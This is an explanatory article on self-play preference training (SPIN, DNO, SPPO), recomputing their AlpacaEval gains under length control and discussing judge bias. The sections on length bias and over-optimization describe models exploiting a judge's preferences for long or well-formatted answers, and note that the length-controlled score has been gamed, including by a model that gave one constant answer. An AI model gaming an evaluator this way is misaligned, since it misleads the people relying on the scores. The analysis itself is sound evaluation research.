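# How reported gains from self-play preference training held up under independent evaluation

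## What did the self-play papers claim, and how did they measure it?

Self-play preference training is a family of methods for improving a language model after its initial training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a fixed rule or a second model selects the better ones, and a training step makes those more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. The methods are called self-play because they are based on the mathematics of a game between two players, one of them an earlier copy of the other.

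Three such methods became well known in the first half of 2024. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Microsoft Research, presented DNO. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPPO, and three members of that team had also worked on SPIN. All three groups worked with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and reported large gains. In the most striking results, from SPPO and DNO, a judge model preferred the small model's answer to that of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, in between 31% and 40% of cases on a widely used test. Before the training, the same small models had won between 7% and 23%.

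### Learning from comparisons

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and researchers call π the policy. Developers usually begin by training the model to reproduce example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes afterwards and uses comparisons in which an annotator, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

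The older way of using such comparisons has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score *r*. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores: P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, to discourage answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

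In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that one step could replace both stages. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rests on the fact that the second stage has an exact solution: the best policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. Read backwards, this means that the reward of an answer equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it. Developers can therefore put that logarithm in place of the reward and train on the comparisons directly. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss to minimise is

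$$
\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)
$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change. At the start, both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the gap between the two logarithms matters, so the loss also falls when both answers become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

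DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes that one score per answer can explain every comparison. That assumption fails when preferences are circular, with answer A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because no three scores can reproduce that pattern. Wu and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that human choices are sometimes circular.

The remedy behind both DNO and SPPO is to define an answer's reward through comparisons alone. The reward is the expected win rate of the answer against the model's own samples:

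$$
r_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\left[P(y \succ y'\mid x)\right]
$$

The reward for an answer *y* is the average probability that *y* wins against answers drawn from the current model π_t. An answer that beats seven out of ten of the model's other attempts has a reward of 0.7. During training, these preferences come from the preference oracle.

This definition sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the answer that the oracle prefers. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In each round, a classical algorithm for finding it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × win rate), where η is a step size, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With η = 1, the probability of an answer with a win rate of 0.9 grows by a factor of about 1.65 per round relative to that of an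 answer with a win rate of 0.4. Both groups prove that this procedure approaches the equilibrium, but their proofs concern a mixture of the models from all rounds. The experiments instead reported each round's model on its own, and they ran for three to six rounds.

### Three recipes

SPIN is the simplest of the methods, and it does without an oracle altogether. Chen and colleagues proceeded as follows.

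1. Start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They used zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on a dataset of 200,000 dialogues called UltraChat200k.
2. Draw 50,000 prompts at random from that same dataset and let the model answer each of them.
3. Pair every answer with the reference answer that the dataset already holds. The reference answer always counts as the winner and the model's own answer always counts as the loser.
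4. Train on these pairs for two epochs (complete passes through the data) with a loss of the same form as DPO, using the previous round's model as π_ref.
5. Repeat with the new model. From the second round on, add the previous round's pairs, which brings the total to 100,000.

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of SPIN, numbered 0 to 3. The reference answer wins by definition, and they prove that training stops changing the model only when its answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. They acknowledge that a model therefore cannot learn from SPIN to surpass its references, and even an answer that is better than the reference counts as a loss.

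The SPIN paper describes the reference answers as human data and presents SPIN as a way to improve a model without help from a stronger one. But the paper also says that the UltraChat dialogues, which supplied those answers, came from OpenAI's Turbo models. SPIN needs no new data from a stronger model, but it does train a 7-billion-parameter model towards the writing of a more capable one.

SPPO drops the reference answers and uses PairRM to compare the model's answers with each other. PairRM is a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. It takes two answers and returns the probability that the first is better.

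1. Take about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of some 60,000, and ignore the answers that come with them.
2. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Compare each answer with all five through PairRM and average the results. This gives an estimated win rate P for every answer.
4. Keep only the answers with the highest and the lowest PairRM score.
5. Adjust the model so that, for each of the two, the logarithm of its change in probability comes close to η(P − ½).

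The last step minimises a squared error:

$$
\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2
$$

This follows from taking logarithms of the game's multiplication rule. The change in an answer's log probability is η times its win rate, minus a rescaling term. Estimating that term takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues replace it with the constant η/2. An answer's probability should then rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

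Suppose PairRM gives an answer a 0.8 probability of beating each of the other four. The comparison with itself counts as 0.5, so P is 0.74 and the target is 0.24η. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so the target is 240 on a logarithmic scale. One pass over 20,000 prompts at a very small learning rate presumably falls far short of that, so in practice the target would mainly set the direction and weight of the update. SPPO still differs from DPO because it gives the winner and the loser separate targets, while DPO fixes only the gap between them. Wu and colleagues consider this important because the DPO loss can lower the loser's probability while barely raising the winner's.

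The SPPO team trained for three rounds, each on a different third of the prompts, in separate runs starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose their training settings using PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts. They stress that SPPO uses no answers or ratings from GPT-4. This is true of the training method, although PairRM itself was trained on human preference datasets.

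DNO relies on a stronger model much more heavily. Rosset and colleagues derive an idealised algorithm from the game, but their published scores come from a practical version that they describe as an iterative form of DPO.

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Add an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, the gold response, as a sixth candidate.
3. Ask GPT-4 Turbo to rate all six side by side on a six-point rubric, which adds up points for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness.
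4. Form pairs with a clear margin. The winner must have a score of 5 or 6 and the loser must lie at least two points below it. When the winner is one of the model's own answers, a margin of one point is enough.
5. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss for at most one epoch, with the current model as π_ref, and mix in a shrinking share of pairs from earlier rounds.
6. Repeat with new prompts.

In theory, the margin rule helps because a pair with a large margin comes closer to the all-or-nothing label that DPO assumes. The idealised algorithm would fit the exact difference between two win rates, but nobody can observe that difference.

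The gold response also makes DNO different in kind from pure self-play, at least in the early rounds. In a run on the UltraFeedback prompts, the first round produced 30,700 pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer beat the model's, and only 4,200 in which the model's answer won. By the third round, the model's answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 32,400 of roughly 50,000 new pairs. Rosset and colleagues regard pairs that the model wins as essential, and they criticise SPIN for ruling them out. However, GPT-4 Turbo also judged which answer won.

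### AlpacaEval 2.0

The headline results for SPPO and DNO come from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of 805 general instructions. The model under test answers each prompt once. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, then compares this answer with a reference answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and predicts which a person would prefer. A less certain preference counts for less, and the average score over all prompts is the raw win rate. GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50% by construction.

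Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this with a regression that predicts what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. If a model writes short answers, its LC win rate can be much higher than its raw win rate.

The test is attractive because it is cheap to run and its rankings resemble those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. Rosset and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.93 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. These correlations describe how the test ranks a broad field of models, so they do not guarantee that it accurately measures the progress of a single model trained to win this kind of comparison.

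DNO has the most overlap between training and evaluation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the gold responses and rated the training pairs, and it was also both the opponent and the judge in the evaluation. SPPO used PairRM for the training preferences and GPT-4 Turbo only for the evaluation.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, a score near 30% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Gains of 11 points or more are far larger than that, but differences of one or two points between rival methods, which the papers also give some weight, could more easily be due to chance.

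Chen and colleagues' main measure of SPIN was the average score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics with fixed correct answers. Their second was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave no AlpacaEval win rate in support of their claims.

### The headline figures

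The table lists each claimed score next to the starting model's score. Win rates and leaderboard averages are percentages, and each gain is the claimed score minus the starting score.

| Method and starting model | Prompts and rounds | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, zephyr-7b-sft-full | 50,000; 4 rounds | Open LLM Leaderboard average | 58.14 | 63.16 | 5.02 |
| SPIN, zephyr-7b-sft-full | 50,000; 3 rounds | MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.78 | 0.84 |
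| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | about 60,000; 3 rounds | LC win rate | 17.11 | 28.53 | 11.42 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | about 60,000; 3 rounds | Raw win rate | 14.72 | 31.02 | 16.30 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 60,000; 3 rounds | LC win rate | 22.92 | 38.77 | 15.85 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 60,000; 3 rounds | Raw win rate | 22.57 | 39.85 | 17.28 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 after one epoch | about 60,000; 3 rounds | LC win rate | 10.76 | 22.59 | 11.83 |
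| DNO, Orca-2.5 after one epoch | about 60,000; 3 rounds | Raw win rate | 6.99 | 24.97 | 17.98 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 after one epoch | about 600,000; 6 rounds | LC win rate | 10.76 | 33.05 | 22.29 |
| DNO, Orca-2.5 after one epoch | about 600,000; 6 rounds | Raw win rate | 6.99 | 34.38 | 27.39 |

SPIN raised the leaderboard average by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Shrinking gains are what one would expect of a method that stops once the model matches its references. Another epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, so the improvement does not come merely from training longer on familiar data. A related model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4 averaged 61.31, about two points below SPIN's final score. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SPIN can outperform DPO even when DPO has extra GPT-4 data.

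Much of the attention to SPPO went to how a small model ranked against larger ones. In the length-controlled ranking that Wu and colleagues published, the Llama-based model scored 38.8%, above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3%) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.4%), a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters. Only Claude 3 Opus (40.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo ranked higher. By raw win rate, the SPPO model even led Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, by more than ten points. These results seem at least as good a reason to question what the test was measuring as to credit the method.

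DNO's 33% comes from the larger of two experiments. With the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts alone, its LC win rate reached 22.59%, a gain of 11.83 points. SPPO gained 11.42 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct with prompts from the same collection and a far weaker oracle. The starting models differ, so these gains do not show which method is better, but they suggest that DNO's higher headline result is due in good part to ten times the data and twice the rounds.

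Results on the other tests judged by GPT-4 were more mixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, SPPO raised the Mistral model's score from 12.6 to 23.3. On MT-Bench the same model rose only from 7.51 to 7.59, after a dip in the first two rounds. The DNO model that did best on AlpacaEval scored 6.97 on MT-Bench, up from 6.88 at the start, even though its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had multiplied. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. More prompts do reduce noise, but that cannot explain why the gain was large on AlpacaEval and almost zero on MT-Bench.

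### Checking "7% to 33%"

In their abstract, Rosset and colleagues report a 33% win rate "even after controlling for response length" and call this an absolute gain of 26% over the initial model, from 7% to 33%. The abstract appears to subtract a raw starting value from a length-controlled final value. The initial model's win rate was 6.99% raw and 10.76% length-controlled, while the final model's was 34.38% raw and 33.05% length-controlled.

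When the starting and trained models are scored the same way, the gain is 22.29 points with length control and 27.39 points without. Rosset and colleagues give both numbers correctly in the caption of their results table, so the 26 points in the abstract looks like an honest mistake. It matters because most people read and repeat the abstract, and a reader who takes the 26 points to be free of length effects overestimates the controlled gain by nearly four points. The mismatch arises because the starting model wrote short answers, about 1,170 characters on average, so correcting for length raises its score.

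The size of DNO's gain also depends on the baseline. Orca-2.5 is a version of Mistral-7B that Microsoft's researchers fine-tuned for three epochs, but DNO started from the checkpoint after the first. The other two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, without any preference training, raised the LC win rate from 10.76% to 15.90%. DNO's gain is therefore 22.29 LC points over the checkpoint it started from, but 17.15 over the finished model. The second figure is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to adopt the method, because it measures the advantage over a model that the same team had already produced with a small fraction of the effort. Neither figure shows how much DNO would have improved the three-epoch model had it started there.

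The LC win rate also rose unevenly. After the first of the six rounds it fell to 8.96%, while the raw win rate rose to 10.67%. After the second it was 14.61%, still below that of the finished Orca-2.5. Over the remaining four rounds it rose to 21.81%, 22.93%, 32.06% and 33.05%. The fifth round accounted for more than nine points of the total gain, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 7.24 to 6.75 in that round.

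## How much of the win-rate gain came from longer answers?

Answer length was an obvious possible explanation for the gains, because it can strongly affect a judge model's preferences. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible. The same request for detail raised the win rate of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, from 18.3% to 24.6%, a gain of about six points from one extra line in the prompt and no training.

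Every SPPO and DNO model behind the headline results wrote longer answers after training, so some of the raw win-rate gain may come from length. Both teams also reported length-controlled (LC) win rates, which can be used to estimate how much.

### The length-control regression

The LC win rate rests on a logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to the judge's preferences. For a model *m*, a reference model *b* and a prompt *x*, with answers z_m and z_b, the predicted probability that the judge prefers z_m is

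$$
q=\sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\right)
$$

The model term measures how strong the two models are overall. The prompt term accounts for how hard each prompt is (γ_x) and how much that difficulty affects each model (ψ). In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's preferences vary with length for this model. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so an answer already much longer than the reference gains little from extra length.

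To obtain the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero. The middle term vanishes, and they average what is left over all 805 prompts:

$$
\mathrm{winrate}^{LC}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]
$$

Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −1 for some prompt, and a long answer contributes a length term of 0.4. The predicted chance of winning is then σ(−0.6), or about 35%, compared with σ(−1), or about 27%, without the length term. GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers average 2,049 characters. For a model that writes shorter answers than the reference, the length term is usually negative, so removing it raises the score.

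The difficulty values γ_x come from one regression over all models on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change published scores. The correction per character can therefore differ between models, because it depends on how the judge's preferences varied with length across each model's own answers.

The method reduced the effect of the prompting trick: GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena over 38 models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a bootstrap test gave this improvement a p-value of 0.07. Dubois and colleagues concede that Arena voters probably have biases of their own, for example towards surface features. Closer agreement with those voters is good evidence that the LC win rate is the better of the two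 measures, but not proof that it is unbiased.

Correcting for length raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were mostly open models with preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

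### Raw and length-controlled gains

The table below compares the gains in raw and LC win rates. The last column shows how much of the raw gain disappears under length control. For comparison, the table includes a model from Snorkel AI, which trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with three rounds of iterative DPO, using PairRM as the preference oracle. Wu and colleagues based their experiments on Snorkel's setup and evaluated its model alongside theirs.

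| Method and starting model | Average length in characters | Raw gain | LC gain | Share of raw gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 to 2,066 | 17.28 | 15.85 | 8% |
| DNO, Orca-2.5, about 600,000 prompts | 1,174 to 2,683 | 27.39 | 22.29 | 19% |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 to 2,163 | 16.30 | 11.42 | 30% |
| DNO, Orca-2.5, about 60,000 prompts | 1,174 to 2,228 | 17.98 | 11.83 | 34% |
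| Snorkel's iterative DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 to 2,736 | 15.50 | 9.28 | 40% |

Controlling for length removes between 8% and 40% of the raw gain. Judging by this regression, longer answers explain a substantial part of the gain in most of these results, but less than half in every case.

Length control changes the scores both before and after training. The untrained Mistral model wrote shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, so length control raises its score by 2.39 points. After SPPO, its answers were slightly longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, and length control lowers its score by 2.49 points. In the smaller DNO run, most of the difference between the raw and length-controlled gains comes from the 3.77 points that length control adds to Orca-2.5's starting score, so part of DNO's raw gain came from lengthening answers that had been shorter than the reference answers.

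These shares also depend on the scale. In the smaller DNO run, the odds of winning grow by a factor of 4.4 using the raw win rate, but only 2.4 with length control. On a log-odds scale, which the regression itself uses, length control removes about 41% of the gain in that run and 27% in the larger one. The shares for SPPO and Snorkel hardly change. Length seems to account for roughly a third of the gain for SPPO on Mistral and for DNO on the smaller set of prompts, but a more exact figure would not be justified.

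SPPO's Mistral results look less impressive round by round. The first round raised the raw win rate by 8.79 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 7.68. The next two rounds together added 7.51 raw points but only 3.74 LC points, so about half of the later gain disappeared under length control. The Llama run does not show this pattern, since its last two rounds added 8.11 raw points and 7.04 LC points. In Wu and colleagues' own DPO run, the raw win rate rose by about three points after the first round while the LC win rate fell by 1.5.

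In the fifth round of DNO's larger run, the LC win rate rose 9.13 points, DNO's largest single improvement, but the raw win rate rose only 5.90 points. The other 3.23 points, more than a third of the gain, came from a smaller length correction rather than from winning more comparisons. The correction shrank from 6.15 points to 2.92, although the answers were only about 6% shorter. The length coefficient is fitted separately for each model, so this can happen whenever the judge's preferences are less closely tied to length in the new model's answers. The long answers may have become better, or the regression may have had more trouble telling length and quality apart.

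Length control can also change the conclusion about a design choice. Rosset and colleagues tested a variant called DNO-Restrictive, which trains only on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer won. Its raw win rate was 19.21%, against 24.97% for full DNO, and they cite this as part of their evidence that a model must also learn from pairs its own answers won. But the restricted variant wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,795 characters against 2,228, and its LC win rate was 21.61% against 22.59%, a difference well within sampling error. Once length is taken into account, the original experiment gives their conclusion little support. The conclusion may still be right, since Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) found a larger LC difference when they re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

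This calculation is impossible for Self-Rewarding 70B, a well-known model that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that both writes answers and judges them. The SPPO and DNO papers both use it as a baseline, but neither lists an LC win rate for it. Between its first and third rounds, its raw win rate rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, while its answers grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Its answers grew by a larger factor than those of any model in the table above, which is a reason for particular caution about its raw gain.

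### Why training makes answers longer

The problem is older than self-play. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that reinforcement learning had consistently made models' answers longer. It cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that optimising for length was a significant factor in the reported improvements from reinforcement learning.

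One cause is the preference oracle. If the oracle tends to pick the longer of two answers, the winners in the training data will be longer on average, and the model learns to write more. Wu and colleagues believe that PairRM has this bias, and use it to explain why IPO, a relative of DPO that produced very long answers, did well when PairRM was the judge. GPT-4 has shown the same tendency. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier evaluation, judged by GPT-4, in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens (words or word fragments) in their answers.

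DNO's answer lengths suggest how strong this effect can be. In the smaller run, the model's sampled answers grew from an average of 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361. Much of the overshoot probably came from GPT-4 Turbo's choices between the model's own answers, even though it was instructed to value conciseness. The full version trained on 25,900 pairs chosen this way, as well as on pairs in which an answer written by GPT-4 Turbo won. GPT-4 Turbo writes at greater length than Orca-2.5 and won most of the early comparisons, but DNO-Restrictive, which trained only on those wins, grew only to 359 words in the same round. Rosset and colleagues describe the jump as "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal" and say they wish they had been better able to control it.

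But a biased oracle cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO can extrapolate from a small length preference in its data. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one of dialogues and one of summaries. The preferred answers were only about 5% and 8% longer on average than the rejected ones, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, well beyond any length the annotators had commonly seen. The effect was stronger with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

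The form of the DPO loss makes this easier. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer has more tokens at which training can widen the gap between winner and loser. If training makes every token of the winner 1% more likely, the log ratio in the loss rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 3 for a 300-token answer. SPPO's squared error contains the same log ratio for the whole answer, so SPPO presumably has this problem too.

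Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a more formal argument. They compare the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the winner's probability with its derivative with respect to the loser's. In absolute terms, the ratio is

$$
\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}
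$$

Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers have much smaller probabilities than short ones. Training concentrates on the less probable answer in each pair, which is likely to be the longer one. If the longer answer won, training mainly makes it more likely. If it lost, training mainly makes it less likely, which does not necessarily make the short winner more likely. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model drifts towards longer answers even if long and short answers win equally often.

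This argument is weaker than it looks because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the answer probabilities directly. By the chain rule, each derivative is multiplied by the corresponding probability, which cancels the ratio. The loss gradients with respect to the winner's and loser's log probabilities are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, whatever the answers' lengths. A long answer still contributes more tokens to the sum.

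Liu and colleagues' experiments fit that simpler explanation well. Their variant of DPO gives less weight to the tokens of the longer answer past the length of the shorter one. Across three model families with 7 to 13 billion parameters, models trained this way gave answers 10% to 40% shorter than those trained with ordinary DPO and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

Park and colleagues added a length term, α(|y_w| − |y_l|), inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the winning and losing answers and α sets the strength of the correction. The term lowers the loss when the winner is longer, so the model learns less from those pairs and more from pairs where the winner is shorter. Among models with the same average answer length, those trained with this term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and close to 15% higher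 on summaries. A good part of what models learn from preference training therefore does not depend on writing more, which agrees with the length-controlled (LC) gains that SPPO and DNO kept.

### Was SPPO's growth moderate?

Wu and colleagues present SPPO as largely avoiding the problem. They call the growth in its answers, from 1,676 to 2,163 characters, "more moderate" than the growth with DPO and IPO, whose answers they say reached 2,736 and 2,654 characters.

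The comparison with DPO is not quite fair, because the figure of 2,736 characters belongs to Snorkel's model. Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO themselves, with the same data, oracle and selection procedure as for SPPO, and it ended at 2,189 characters, only 26 more than SPPO. The IPO figure is also slightly off, since their results table lists 2,760 characters for its last round, but IPO's answers grew far more than SPPO's on either number. SPPO still did better than their own DPO run at nearly the same length, with an LC win rate of 28.53% against 22.30%, and a difference of 26 characters cannot explain that six-point gap.

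A better argument for SPPO comes from an experiment that Wu and colleagues ran for another purpose, to learn how precisely SPPO has to estimate an answer's win rate. The standard version estimates it by comparing each answer with all five samples. A variant that needs less compute uses only the best and worst of the five. After three rounds, the two versions compared as follows.

| SPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
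|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate estimated from five samples | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |
| Win rate estimated from two samples | 28.26 | 28.22 | 1,961 |

The two-sample variant of SPPO wrote answers about 200 characters shorter than the standard version's. Its raw win rate was 2.80 points lower, but its length-controlled win rate was only 0.27 points lower. In the variant's last round, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.91% to 28.26% while its answers became slightly shorter. This is a single run, but it shows that SPPO can improve a model on this test without making it more verbose. It also suggests that nearly three points of the 31% raw win rate in the headline results came from unnecessary length.

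### What length control leaves out

Length is probably not the only distortion in AlpacaEval, so controlling for it with the LC win rate may not be enough. For example, *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) combined iterative DPO with a length penalty, and its 7-billion-parameter model reached an LC win rate of 50.5% without writing substantially longer answers. Preference training can probably also raise the LC win rate in ways that have little to do with general ability. That is more plausible than the literal reading of the score, which is that a small open model was as good as GPT-4 Turbo.

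Formatting may also explain part of the gain. Dubois and colleagues mention that judge models also favour answers with lists and answers that resemble their own. They point out that one could add such features to the regression in the same way as length, but the LC win rate has no terms for them. A model that learns to format its answers more neatly therefore keeps any advantage this brings. Rosset and colleagues describe better organisation as one of the improvements in DNO's answers. This may well help readers, but the LC win rate does not separate the effect of organisation on the judge's preference from the effect of content.

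Chatbot Arena had the same problem with human voters. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages to the statistical model behind the ratings. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, it covers formatting as well as length. However, style control applies to Arena votes, so it does not correct the AlpacaEval scores that the claims for SPPO and DNO are based on.

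The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which a model wrote relatively long answers with prompts on which it wrote shorter ones. If nearly all of its answers exceed the reference by a similar amount, the effect of length is hard to distinguish from general quality. Dubois and colleagues also restrain the length coefficient slightly, so that the regression attributes differences to the model term first. For a model whose answers are uniformly long, this would leave part of the length advantage in the LC score. DNO's larger run, whose answers averaged about 30% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, is the headline result most exposed to this risk.

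The prompting experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the length effect can remain after length control. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible, its LC win rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3%. The same request raised the LC win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 30.2% to 33.8%, but barely changed Mixtral's. Changing the prompt can therefore produce an LC gain of three to five points. The gains of SPPO and DNO are two to six times as large, so a remaining length effect of this size could explain only part of them.

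Length control can also correct too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that do not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which does. A user who asked for a thorough explanation would want some of that information, and the LC win rate may discount it along with the padding. A more direct test would compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, instead of predicting the result of such a comparison.

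The regression can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the reference and of similar length. With no restraint on the length coefficient, the regression attributed the many losses to brevity and raised the score from a raw win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%. Restraining the coefficient lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. Tsai and colleagues report that in 2025 Zheng and colleagues achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% with a model that gave the same answer to every prompt. Nothing suggests that the SPPO or DNO teams tried to game the test.

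## Do the gains survive a change of judge?

Length control corrects for one known bias in a judge. A more general check is to evaluate the model with a judge that was not used in training. That judge should also prefer the model's new answers if they are better, but the gain should shrink if the model has mainly learned preferences specific to its preference oracle.

We can test whether SPPO's gains survive a change of judge, because PairRM supplied its training preferences and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. DNO used GPT-4 Turbo for both, so its results don't allow this test.

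### How a model over-optimizes

Over-optimization means that a model keeps improving on its training signal while the quality that signal is meant to measure stalls or falls. It happens because every oracle makes mistakes. Suppose the oracle's score for an answer is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of five answers then scores 1.64 points above the mean, but its quality is only 0.82 points above the mean because half of its lead is error.

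Random errors by the oracle do limited harm because they have no pattern for the model to learn. Systematic errors are worse. If the oracle overrates a certain tone or layout on every prompt, the winning answers will tend to share it and the model will learn to produce it.

Repeated rounds can strengthen this effect. Each round starts from a model that has already picked up some of the habits that the oracle rewards. As the answers become more alike in quality, the oracle's errors decide a larger share of the comparisons. The oracle also stays the same while the answers it compares look less and less like those in its training data. The reference policy limits how far the model moves in each round, but SPPO and DNO both replace it with the latest model after every round, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model.

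Rosset and colleagues note that each round of DNO builds on answers from the round before, so errors in the ratings carry over. The only remedy they see is to go back to the round that introduced the error, which wastes time and money.

### PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo disagree

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO, iterative DPO and IPO, using the same prompts and oracle. IPO resembles DPO but uses a squared error to pull the gap between the winner's and the loser's log ratios towards a fixed target. Wu and colleagues then used PairRM to compare the models' answers with each other, and GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with the AlpacaEval reference answers.

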